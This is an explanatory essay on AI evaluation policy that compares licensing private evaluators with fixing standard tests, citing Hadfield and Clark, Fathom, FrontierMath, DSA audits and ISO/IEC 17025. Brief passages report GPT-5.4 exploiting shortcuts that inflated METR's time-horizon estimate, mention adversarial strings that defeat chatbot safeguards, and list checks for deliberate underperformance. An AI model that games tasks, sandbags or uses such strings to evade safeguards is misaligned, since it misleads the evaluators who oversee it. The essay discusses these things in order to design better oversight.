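# Accrediting AI evaluators instead of standardizing AI tests

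## The case for approving evaluators and leaving the method to them

Supporters of approving evaluators argue that by the time a government has written a test for AI systems into a regulation, the test is out of date, and the body that wrote it cannot rewrite it fast enough. Many systems in daily use have no ready-made test anyway, so whoever evaluates them has to build one. An evaluator's skill and honesty change far more slowly than the content of a good test, so a government can regulate those qualities. If several approved evaluators compete, their methods should improve without officials having to design the improvements.

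### What government keeps and what the evaluator decides

In a regulatory market, companies must buy regulation from a licensed private firm of their choice, and the state regulates those firms. Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, set out the general idea in a 2017 book, *Rules for a Flat World*. Hadfield and Jack Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, applied it to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) and developed it at length in *Regulatory Markets* (2023).

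Government sets the outcome, which can be a number (a ceiling on accident rates for self-driving cars) or a principle (public confidence in road safety). It requires companies to hire a licensed private regulator, audits the results, and can suspend or revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients don't achieve the outcome. The private regulator decides nearly everything else, including which rules to write, which data to demand, which tests to run, and whether to build software that continuously monitors a client's system. With government authorisation, it may also collect fines. A private regulator is therefore more than an evaluator, because it can give its clients orders as well as test their systems.

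Hadfield and Clark's worked example is red-teaming, in which hired attackers probe a system for weaknesses. The risk they consider is that an advanced model helps someone make a biological weapon. The government sets a date by which developers must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company. An expert group judges licence applicants on one general principle, which is whether their work warrants high confidence that a model under state-of-the-art attack will not make it easier for non-state actors to produce listed toxins. The experts decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean, and they reassess licensees often in the early years. Specific metrics may come later, but at the start there is no required list of questions to put to every model.

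Separating the goal from the method addresses two faults that Hadfield and Clark find in the usual approach of leaving the detail to private standards bodies. First, the standards bodies don't supply the detail. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside a company, requires a policy, impact assessments and logs, but lets the company decide what "fair" means in measurable terms. Second, some of the detail is political. Technical committees consist largely of engineers whose employers will adopt the standard, and when a committee chooses a statistical measure of bias, it makes a kind of decision that courts and legislatures make in other areas. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make that choice and technical firms to work out how to check compliance.

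Fathom, a US policy nonprofit, promotes a narrower version built on independent verification organisations, or IVOs, which verify and certify companies but do not run their affairs as a private regulator might. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, written during the 2025 fight in Congress over freezing state AI laws, proposes that a state or federal government set goals for safety and acceptable risk and authorise the IVOs. The IVOs then write the technical criteria that show whether a company has met the goals. Certification is voluntary, but a state can encourage companies to apply by offering certified ones some protection from lawsuits. California has since legislated for IVOs in SB 813, which Fathom (2026) sponsored.

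By June 2026 Fathom had hardened its position. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* would make verification compulsory where the danger is catastrophic (cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, AI that improves itself) and keep it voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. The IVOs would choose their own methods and examine the models with their own tools. Fathom contrasts this with a proposal from OpenAI under which a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would set the audit methodology and leave the safety outcome open. Fathom wants rules to set the outcome instead, arguing that a rule about methodology fixes how to measure safety but not how safe is safe enough.

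### Do tests really age that fast?

The most dramatic case is FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems published by the research group Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025, the month Tier 4 launched, OpenAI's o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, and most other leading models scored zero (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro later reached 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on its release in September 2026 (李, 2026, *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*), and by the end of that month it had solved the last problem that every model had failed (henry, 2026, *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*).

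Tier 4 went from nearly impossible to nearly useless as a test in fourteen months, while European standards bodies were still working on the technical standards for the EU's AI Act. They began that work in May 2023 and, according to Hadfield and Clark, expected to finish in 2026.

The scores at the two ends of the curve come from different versions of the test. Of the fifty Tier 4 problems, Epoch corrected twelve and removed seven in June 2026, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct answer is marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so some of the rise from 38% to 97.6% probably comes from these changes, though it is unclear how much. The earlier rise, from 6.3% to 38%, was measured on the old version. The errors also support the case against fixed tests. They remained in an expert-vetted benchmark for almost a year, and a regulator that had adopted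 the July 2025 version would have adopted them too.

Epoch's next step is more awkward for the argument, because it shows that a fixed test can be renewed in time. On 1 September 2026, just before Astra came out, Epoch released a replacement. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes it as 68 significant problems that were still open in August. Every model gets the same problems and the same budget of $300 a problem, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that Astra scored 3%. A supporter of approved evaluators would reply that a single expert group renewed the test without needing anyone's consent, which is the freedom they want evaluators to have.

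China is a harder case because an official body there also moved quickly. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a national standards committee had translated them into numerical requirements. Developers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, a bank of at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and another of at least 500 that it should not. When tested on a sample of these questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second. Hadfield and Clark describe the standard and accept that it is quick and concrete. They answer that nobody yet knows how it affects the quality or cost of the systems, and that a one-party state can intervene in companies in ways that democracies cannot. One could add that the standard was quick partly because it sets the size of the question banks and the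 pass marks but leaves the hard part, assembling the banks, to developers.

FrontierMath also measures ability, and a test of ability stops being useful once every model scores near 100%, because it no longer separates them. A safety test that every product passes may still be working as intended. Hadfield and Clark themselves mention Canada's flammability rule for dolls, under which a sample of fabric fails if it catches fire within one second and the flame travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. That rule would still be useful if every doll passed. The reply has to be that attackers, unlike fire, learn new methods. Researchers have trained models to produce strings of apparently meaningless characters that defeat a chatbot's safeguards when a user adds them to a request. A model vulnerable to this trick could pass a test based on a list of forbidden questions written before the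 trick was discovered. This reply seems right for deliberate misuse, but it is much less obviously right for, say, a hiring tool's error rates across groups, where a fixed measure could remain useful for years.

### Systems that nobody has written a test for

Updating tests quickly matters only where a test already exists, and some uses of AI have none. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, gives two examples from practice in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*. In one, an insurer uses an AI agent to judge whether a customer's challenge to a decision is valid. In the other, an AI system in a car helps the driver navigate, and the client worries that it will distract the driver. No benchmark covers either. Chowdhury's team has to turn "distracted driving" into something it can measure, then build a setting in which to measure it. The same product may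 need a different evaluation if its users are under 18, have disabilities, or live somewhere else.

The case against a central catalogue of tests looks strong because a government could never write tests for every use of a general-purpose model. It could instead approve people who know how to write them.

But Chowdhury also says that in every engagement the company helps the client define what "good" is, because no standard does. In a 2024 workshop talk, summarised that year in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Chowdhury criticised companies that write their own tests and grade themselves. Letting a client help set the pass mark recreates part of that problem, which should worry anyone who wants independent evaluation. The arrangement also scales badly because each job starts from scratch. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL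 AI, told Fathom that numbers from different firms are hard to compare when each invents its own approach.

Fathom proposes regulating what an evaluation must achieve by setting minimum technical criteria for each field ("floors, not ceilings"). Chowdhury similarly wants standards to specify an evaluation's goals without prescribing an exact test. Under this approach, the client no longer decides alone what counts as "good". Evaluators also can't be left with all of the method, because someone else has to write the minimum criteria and keep them current.

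The coverage argument is weaker for the most advanced general models, because there are few of them and governments are concerned about a short list of dangers. A common test of whether these models help with bioweapons is at least conceivable, unlike a common test for every AI insurance agent and dashboard assistant.

### Does last year's skill carry over to agents?

Fathom relies on the precedent of laws that license people whose techniques change. It argues that the institutions of older professions, such as accreditation, independence rules and liability, transfer well to AI even though those professions' technical methods mostly do not. For example, an auditor with a financial stake in the client has a conflict of interest whatever the client makes. Brown would build accreditation first, because clients cannot tell who is able to do the work. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI raised a similar problem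 at the 2024 workshop, saying that no clear framework showed which outside evaluators to trust, and in which areas.

Evaluators' honesty is probably as stable as this suggests, but the stability of their competence is more doubtful, as agents show. An agent carries out a chain of actions, so the evaluator has to judge the whole sequence, including what happens when something unexpected occurs partway through. Brown calls agents the hardest systems to test because they can meet such a large range of situations. If the company has not built the means to repeat a test, an outside auditor can attack the system and see what breaks, or test components separately and then judge the whole system from the results.

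The evaluator's engineering also affects the result. The software around a model, often called a harness, supplies its tools, memory and budget. On ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with a different adapter. The news site EconoTimes (2026) attributes both results to the foundation that runs the benchmark. An evaluator who was excellent at questioning chatbots in 2024 but had never built a harness could, in good faith, report the lower score as the limit of the model's ability.

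Some of the older skills carry over, such as framing a question, sampling properly and claiming no more than the evidence supports. Skill at drawing out what a model can do goes out of date much faster. Hadfield and Clark's scheme allows for this by making licences depend on repeated review of what licensees achieve. That is sensible, but the reviewers then face the speed problem too. They must know what good agent testing looks like this year, or they will renew the licences of people who don't. Hadfield and Clark admit that government would still need its own technical staff, but they argue that watching five or ten private regulators is easier than watching a thousand companies.

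### What would approved evaluators compete on?

Hadfield and Clark imagine seven firms offering to check that facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistics on samples of the system's output, and one convenes jury-like panels to consider individual cases. One country licenses all seven. Another distrusts the juries and licenses six, and a third distrusts checks on training data and licenses only the other four. A company chooses a regulator licensed where it wants to sell. This allows new methods to be tried without any government having to commit to one, and gives investors a reason to fund more.

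Yet Hadfield and Clark say explicitly that private regulators compete on cost and efficiency rather than quality, because the licence is supposed to guarantee that each of them reaches the government's outcome. Competition should therefore produce cheaper ways to reach the required level, but it gives a regulator little reason to exceed that level, since its customer is the company it examines.

This approach then depends on whether government can see the outcome. With self-driving cars, it can count crashes, and the figures would reveal a firm that cut corners. With bioweapons, several years without an attack would look the same whether the red-teaming was excellent or careless. If evaluators in that market competed on price, they would cut back on the work that nobody can observe. Open-ended investigation is the obvious candidate because it is expensive. *California is deciding who may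 verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that one inquiry by the evaluation group METR used $400,000 worth of tokens, which OpenAI paid for.

Hadfield and Clark see much of this danger. They expect rivals to expose one another's cheating, and they suggest limits on market share and rules that make switching easy. They also cite two cases as warnings against their own model. Credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis were shielded from liability and had no formal oversight, and the Federal Aviation Administration had far too little money to supervise Boeing's 737 MAX properly. They argue that the scheme works only if government is willing to fund oversight of the regulators and revoke their licences. They also concede that two or three developers may be too few to sustain a competitive market of regulators, and the frontier of AI has close to that number.

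Fathom, one of the idea's main promoters, said in June 2026 that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the mandatory one, and it left open whether there should be a single IVO or many. It is therefore less sure of competition in the mandatory tier, where the stakes are highest. The rest of the argument does not depend on competition, because a single licensed body or a government institute could also choose its own methods, change them as models change and build tests where none exist.

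## The case for fixing the tests first, and proposals that combine the two

To approve evaluators, a government has to be able to tell good ones from bad ones. People who would settle the tests first doubt that anyone can do this yet. An accreditor needs a standard for judging applicants, and AI experts don't agree on what a sufficient test looks like. Until they do, an official certificate mostly confirms a reputation that the evaluator already had. They also object that a law can't attach consequences to results that nobody can compare, and that if evaluators can choose their own methods, their clients will want to influence the choice.

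### Accredited against what?

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considers three ways to raise the quality of outside checks on AI systems: certifying the people who do them, certifying their procedures, or accrediting their firms. It concludes that the market is too immature for certifying procedures or accrediting firms. Accreditors have few standards to use, and those are narrow. The national accreditation body was also still piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. The government chose to begin with a code of ethics and a skills framework for a future AI assurance profession.

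Shea Brown of BABL AI gives the reasoning behind this objection in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). Auditors who examine something other than past financial accounts can follow an international standard called ISAE 3000, which requires criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. An auditor can check a claim that a hiring system selects people from different groups at rates within a stated tolerance, but not a claim that the system is fair. Accountants get their criteria from recognised bodies, whereas AI auditors usually have to develop criteria for each job and then decide whether those criteria are good enough.

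A criterion prescribes less than a fixed test, because it states what must be true but not how to check it. Brown expects complex AI systems to keep needing flexible methods, so the argument supports agreeing on what counts as good before approving evaluators, but not prescribing every task and scoring rule. The UK government also warns that certifying a procedure too early can suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. Fixed tests have the same problem, because a government can't write the test if experts can't agree on what good testing is.

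### When auditors set their own criteria

The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year, and leaves the auditor to set the criteria for judging compliance. Nineteen companies published their first reports at the end of 2024.

*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) found that EY, the accounting firm that audited Facebook, mostly copied the law's wording as its criteria. Where the wording was vague, EY sometimes added "management's definition", such as Facebook's definition of "timely" as 72 hours. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, made Meta responsible for interpretation, and Holznagel found no case of EY calling one of Meta's definitions inadequate. EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give an opinion on the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms.

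Here the client supplied some of the criteria it was judged by, which is what critics of open methods fear. The results were also hard to compare. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* examines how the auditors of eight platforms handled one rule on influencer marketing. All eight platforms passed, although the auditors interpreted the rule differently and checked it with varying rigour. The Knight-Georgetown Institute likewise concludes that the value of these audits depends on which firm does them and how it defines the terms.

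Brown and Holznagel draw different lessons. Brown, whose firm lobbied for the EU to use the ISAE 3000 model, thinks the audit framework held up but auditors lacked technical criteria for judging algorithms. Holznagel thinks the law already contained the criterion, that auditors should have interpreted it, and that some disagreement between them would be healthy, as it is between lower courts. Holznagel's best evidence is FTI Consulting's audit of X under the same rules. FTI ran readability tests on X's terms and conditions, disclosed its benchmark, and criticised X's risk assessments.

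X then hired a different auditor, BDO. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* presents the change as X's response to the criticism. So when criteria are open, an auditor can interpret them strictly, but the client can then hire a different one. This is a bigger problem with unsupervised auditors than with accredited ones, because an accreditor could discipline a firm that adopts its client's definitions. To do that, though, the accreditor would need a view of which definitions were right.

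### Thresholds need a shared ruler

The argument for fixed tests is strongest where a law depends on a number. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given level of reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of its successes, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

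If a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above ten hours, whether it covered GPT-5.4 would depend on how the evaluator treated the shortcuts. A developer would then have a reason to hire an evaluator who excluded many of them. The result would also depend on the evaluator's budget. When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget in a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the top budget.

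A legal threshold therefore needs at least a common scoring rule and a common budget. A law that sets a goal in words, as in Hadfield and Clark's bioweapons example, needs these much less, because an expert group judges whether the work as a whole justifies confidence.

Brown sees no need to choose between the two camps. Brown told Fathom that home-made tests threaten evaluators' independence as well as comparability, but would still build accreditation first. These views are compatible because accreditation gives others reason to trust the evaluator, and agreed criteria help them understand what the evaluator's work showed. Most of the detailed proposals standardize some parts of testing and leave others to the evaluator.

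### Grading the depth of an audit

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that audits of leading AI developers follow a standardised process, with the auditor free to choose the specific methods and metrics. Each audit would also carry one of four AI Assurance Levels, showing how deeply the auditor looked and how much it took on trust.

At level 1, an auditor typically spends a few weeks, or at most a few months, on a single system. It can query several versions of the model, switch off safety filters and run its own private tests, but it takes the company's statements largely at face value. It should find dangerous abilities that show up under standard methods, but it will miss those that require skilled elicitation and anything the company deliberately hides. The audit would cost very roughly $300,000 to $600,000.

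A Level 2 audit takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and covers the company's practices as well as its systems. The auditor gets partial access to the model's internals, interviews staff, reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. This can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but probably not a sustained cover-up.

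By level 3 the lead auditor stays for years, with full access to every model and authority to examine any part of the company. It should detect most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs. Someone other than the company must fund the audit.

Level 4 is for a company that may be doing everything it can to cheat. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues would use it, for example, to verify an agreement between the United States and China. They estimate that an audit at either of the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. They recommended level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

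With these levels, a law could require a certain depth of audit without naming a test that would soon be out of date. The scheme also includes accreditation and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for US financial auditors. But two honest auditors working at level 1 could use different private tests and reach different conclusions about the same model. Readers also depend most on the company's word at level 1, and accredited auditors are not involved until level 2.

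### Fixing the report, and some of the method

Readers could make more sense of such a disagreement if both auditors disclosed what they had done. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer a checklist for this, developed with 23 experts and limited for now to benchmarks of chemical and biological ability. It has six parts:

- the threat that the test relates to;
- how its makers built and scored it;
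- how the evaluator elicited the model's abilities;
- how the model performed;
- how people performed, or some other baseline;
- how the developer interpreted the results.

Some of STREAM's items are demanding. A report should state which results would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out, and how much time was available to interpret the results before release. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer shows it to an outside body, such as a government AI institute, and prints that body's statement in the report. McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A bad test with a full description would score well, although an expert reader could then see that it was bad.

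Government AI institutes have issued more detailed guidance on methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The main rule in its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, issued in July 2026 for outside evaluators, is that scoring should always be comparable, while elicitation may vary with the purpose. Evaluators should hold prompts and settings constant when testing whether a prompt works better on one model than another, but adapt them when looking for the limit of a model's ability, because a prompt that a model handles badly reveals little about what the model can do.

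Adapting the prompts risks tuning them to the specific test questions. The network suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets: a handful for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that the evaluator leaves alone until the final run. Evaluators should also keep full logs and a record of the settings they tried and dropped.

This division is sensible, but it covers only automated tests that already exist. The network leaves out red-teaming, agents, studies of whether AI helps people do harm, building new tests, and interpreting results. Supporters of approved evaluators want those evaluators to be free to choose their own methods in much the same areas.

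In its May 2026 guidance, OpenAI proposes a similar rule for agents, that the choice of harness should depend on the claim being tested. To show the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user would. To compare models, it should fix the tasks, scoring and budget, and use either one harness or a set of harnesses chosen in advance. To test safeguards, it should mount the strongest credible attack for the relevant kind of adversary within a defined budget. The evaluator should report the claim, the setup, the budget and how it checked for shortcuts, refusals, leaked answers, broken questions and deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also asks those who test its models' capabilities to include at least one baseline run in Codex, its own coding agent. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI presents such practices as a basis for standards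 that would make performance checks comparable.

OpenAI is advising the evaluators who test its own models. Its advice on capability is hard to dismiss as self-serving, since better elicitation tends to produce higher and more alarming scores. Its advice on safeguards deserves more suspicion. OpenAI warns that too large a budget can make a weakness look worse than it is. That may be true, but the developer shouldn't be the one to decide how large is too large.

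### Tests that a government might run itself

Government could also keep the most sensitive tests and leave the rest to private evaluators. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in designing audits and in collecting and judging the evidence. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and the public body judges only the auditors. Public bodies tended to do more where a few firms dominated the industry and where the potential harm was severe, the risks uncertain, the checks expensive and the information sensitive.

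Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of less sensitive audits favours private firms.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

For AI, they conclude that public bodies should be directly involved in testing for critical risks when the tests require access to a model's internals or to sensitive information. Private firms could do governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks, and government would accredit their expertise. A public body in a jurisdiction the size of the US or EU might need hundreds of staff. That estimate comes from scaling other regulators' staffing to a $25 billion AI industry, and it ranges from 100–200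 people based on medical device regulation to 1,250–2,000 based on nuclear cybersecurity regulation.

The study records who does the auditing but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Regulators' heavy involvement in aviation is therefore weak evidence that they should be involved in AI. Aviation also produced the 737 MAX, one of the cases Hadfield and Clark use to warn about underfunded oversight. A better argument is that there are so few frontier developers that one institute could plausibly test them all. It could keep its questions secret and replace them when they became outdated.

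But secrecy doesn't require government to write every test. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out that much of the work on biological evaluations needs no security clearance. They propose nine criteria for choosing who writes each test, including urgency, cost, expertise and incentives, and list accreditation as one way to build up a private market.

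### What each position fixes

| Position | People | Process | Content of the test | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve the evaluators (Hadfield and Clark) | Government licence | Evaluator's choice | Evaluator's choice, towards an outcome set by government | Open, but government audits results |
| Fix the tests first | Anyone able to run the test | Fixed | Fixed | Score against a common scale or pass mark |
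| AI Assurance Levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Accreditation from level 2 | Standard process, with depth and access set by level | Auditor's choice | Standard structure, including the level |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | Open | Open | Open | Fixed checklist |
| Government institutes' guidance (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | Open | Recommended steps, with comparable scoring | Evaluator's choice among existing tests | Full logs and settings |
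| Developer's guidance (OpenAI) | Open | Harness depends on the claim | Mostly open | Recommended disclosures |
| Public testing of critical risks (Stein and colleagues) | Public staff or appointees | Set with public involvement | Set with public involvement | Open |

The two sides part on four questions:

1. **Can anyone certify competence in AI evaluation?** Supporters of accreditation think that experts can recognise good work before they agree on a standard test. Their critics think the agreement has to come first.
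2. **Do evaluators stay independent when the developer pays?** A fixed test leaves less to negotiate, while accreditation relies on rules about money and on the threat of losing approval.
3. **How far can results from different evaluators be compared?** Numerical thresholds need more uniformity than a general judgement that a system is safe enough.
4. **Which arrangement is harder to game?** Developers can train a model to pass a test they know in advance. If the method is open, they can shop for a lenient evaluator instead.

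## How laboratory accreditation works: ISO/IEC 17025

Many governments already rely on approved testers for other products. A laboratory that measures the lead in paint or the strength of steel can ask a national accreditation body to assess it against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, whose current edition dates from 2017. China's accreditor, CNAS, had accredited 24,093 laboratories and other assessment bodies by the end of August 2026, about a fifth of the world total, according to Legal Daily's *193万份有效认证证书全球领跑* (2026). Accreditation assesses the tester rather than the product, which appeals to people who want to approve AI evaluators. But an accreditor approves a laboratory for particular tests, so laboratories have less freedom over their methods than those people want.

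### What a laboratory has to show

Suppose a laboratory wants accreditation to measure how yellow a piece of plastic is. The standard first requires it to be impartial. The laboratory must keep looking for commercial, financial or other pressures that could bias its results, and show how it removes or reduces them. The plastic's maker may still pay for the test, and may even own the laboratory.

The laboratory also decides what training and skill each job needs, checks that its staff have them, and authorises particular people to run the test, change the method or sign reports.

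A colour-measuring instrument drifts, so the laboratory calibrates it against a reference tile of known colour. Another laboratory measured that tile against a better standard, and so on back to a national one. This unbroken chain of comparisons, each with a stated uncertainty, is called metrological traceability. Because of it, readings taken in Shanghai and London can be compared.

The laboratory can follow a published method or write its own. If it follows a published method, it has to verify that its people and equipment can carry out the method properly. If it writes or changes a method, it has to validate the method by producing evidence that it suits its purpose. For example, the laboratory might measure samples with known values, vary the conditions to see whether the result holds, or compare its results with those from an established method.

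The laboratory then has to estimate the uncertainty of its results. For an AI benchmark, the simplest part of the calculation treats the questions as a random sample. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 40% on 200 questions, this is √(0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 3.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 33% to 47%. The laboratory would also have to account for everything else that affects the score, such as the prompt, the token budget and errors in the answer key, which can matter much more than sampling error.

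Uncertainty matters most when a result has to count as a pass or a fail. Suppose a rule allows a score of at most 45% on a test of a dangerous ability. A model that scores 40%, with an interval reaching up to 47%, passes if the laboratory compares only the score with the limit, but fails if the whole interval has to lie below the limit. ISO/IEC 17025 calls this choice a decision rule. Unless the test specification already contains one, the laboratory agrees on the rule with the customer in advance and states it in the report. An AI evaluator's customer is usually the developer, so a law that relies on such results should probably set the decision rule itself.

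Between jobs, the laboratory keeps checking its own work by repeating tests, retesting old samples and testing samples whose values the operator doesn't know. Its reports must identify the item and the method, and state that the results apply only to the items tested.

A report can also contain opinions, for example on why the plastic turned yellow. If a laboratory wants its accreditation to cover these opinions, the accreditor has to assess that work too. European Accreditation's *EA 4/23* (2025) requires the laboratory to document the limits of the opinions it offers, the competence of the staff involved and how it reports the opinions. Accrediting opinions could matter a good deal for AI, because whether a system is "safe enough to release" is more an opinion than a measurement.

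### From application to suspension

The plastics laboratory needs a documented quality management system before it can be accredited, as LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* explains. The American accreditor ANAB sets out the next steps in *ISO/IEC 17025 Testing Laboratory Accreditation*. The laboratory asks for a quote, applies and sends in its documents. It can have a preliminary assessment before the actual assessment.

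Assessors then visit the laboratory. They examine its management system, question staff and trace a few old reports back to the raw readings. Technical experts watch staff perform some of the tests the laboratory wants accreditation for. If an expert sees an analyst skip a calibration, the laboratory has to find the cause, correct it and send evidence of the correction. People who took no part in the assessment then decide whether to accredit the laboratory.

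Accreditation lasts only while the laboratory keeps meeting the requirements, a condition that the UK's accreditor, UKAS, prints on its certificates. ISO/IEC 17011, the standard for accreditors, requires them to assess laboratories on site at least every two years. If the plastics laboratory's work deteriorates, the accreditor can suspend or withdraw its accreditation, altogether or for the affected tests. The laboratory can continue testing, but it can't present those results as accredited. How much this affects the laboratory's business depends on whether customers or the law require accreditation.

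Watching a test works well when the test takes ten minutes and the analyst follows written steps. An investigation of an AI agent can take weeks, and its quality depends on what the evaluator decides to try next. An assessor on a short visit would see few of those decisions.

### Recognition in other countries

A national accreditor's approval would be worth little abroad if other countries doubted the accreditor. Accreditors therefore evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and those that pass agree to recognise one another's accreditations. This recognition is easier because they apply the same requirements to laboratories. For example, CNAS's *检测和校准实验室能力认可准则* (2018), which contains China's criteria, is a Chinese version of ISO/IEC 17025.

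UKAS describes the principle behind these arrangements as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". ILAC ran them for laboratories and IAF ran them for certifiers until 1 January 2026, when Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, a non-profit society registered in New Zealand, replaced both international bodies. According to IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026), existing accreditations remain valid under the new body's single arrangement, and regional groups still support the peer evaluations.

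For AI, this arrangement could spare a developer from repeating the same test in every country. But it covers a laboratory's competence at a test, and doesn't oblige a foreign regulator to agree that the test is the right one. A Korean laboratory's report could be reliable and still be no use to a European regulator if European law requires testing for something else.

### Accredited for which tests?

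IAS's *ISO/IEC Standard 17025*, a guide from another American accreditor, defines accreditation as recognition that a laboratory is competent to perform specific tests. Applicants first choose an accreditor and list the tests and methods they want accredited, and this list becomes the scope of accreditation. CNAS's *ISO/IEC 17025 认可证书* (2026) for Donghua University's testing laboratory in Shanghai runs to 89 pages. Each entry names an object, a property and a standard or method, starting with the yellowness of plastics. Changing or adding to such a list normally requires a new evaluation by the accreditor, as INAB's *Flexible scope for ISO 17025 and ISO 15189 testing laboratories* (2024) explains for Ireland.

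China also runs a separate, even stricter state approval for test laboratories, called CMA. Under the State Administration for Market Regulation's *市场监管总局关于对检验检测机构资质认定实施“一单一库”管理的公告* (2026), laboratories can apply only for tests in an official library. Existing approvals for other tests end when the laboratory's certificate expires.

A laboratory's scope of accreditation indicates what it is accredited to test more accurately than its name does. In June 2026 a Polish centre announced accreditation for its "ICT/AI" testing facility, but the scope given in NASK's *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) covers security tests for internet-connected consumer devices and no tests of AI.

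Accreditation therefore normally depends on a documented method, since an assessor can't judge whether staff are doing a test properly without knowing what the test is. For example, a standard for measuring how a biometric system's performance varies across demographic groups went on sale in October 2024. By February 2025, the biometrics laboratory BixeLab was the first in the world accredited for it, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab accredited by NIST for biometric bias testing*.

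An AI evaluator would have to document its method before an accreditor could approve it, and people who want to settle the tests first can fairly cite this sequence. But the method wouldn't have to be an official one written by the government, because a laboratory's scope of accreditation can include methods that the laboratory wrote and validated itself.

### How far a laboratory can change its methods

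A fixed scope causes problems even in slow-moving fields. European Accreditation has addressed a question about test methods whose old versions disappear from the publisher's website when a new version comes out. Accreditors handle such problems with a flexible scope, the closest precedent for letting AI evaluators choose their own methods.

Under guidance from ILAC (2010), the laboratory may modify methods it developed, adopt updated versions of standard methods and introduce similar new ones, all without telling the accreditor in advance. The new or modified method must not use a measurement principle that the original scope doesn't cover.

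To get a flexible scope, a laboratory must show that it can control the changes it makes. In the United States, the accreditor analyses the risk before granting one, according to ANSI's *Flexible Scope of Accreditation*. UKAS has separate procedures for assessing these scopes at the start and for checking them afterwards. The accreditor therefore judges how well the laboratory develops and validates methods, which is close to what supporters of approved evaluators want.

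European Accreditation's *EA Requirements for the Accreditation of Flexible Scopes* (2019) starts from the principle that a description of a laboratory's competence must still be clearly visible to its customers. A scope that listed only "AI safety testing" would be hard to reconcile with that principle.

An AI testing laboratory with a flexible scope for question-and-answer tests of biological knowledge could replace leaked questions, or write harder ones, within days. That would solve much of the problem of tests going out of date, which FrontierMath illustrates. The accreditor would probably need to evaluate the laboratory again before accrediting it to study whether a model helps novices do laboratory work, because such a study measures what people do.

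Tests of agents are harder to classify as modified or new, because "measurement principle" has no settled meaning in AI. In chemistry, weighing a substance and measuring the light it absorbs are plainly different principles. Giving a model a calculator looks like a modification of an existing test, while letting it act for days in a simulated company network looks like something new, and many cases fall in between. Flexible scope suits an evaluator who keeps renewing a known kind of test, but it would help much less with one-off jobs like Chowdhury's.

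### Scoring laboratories on the same item

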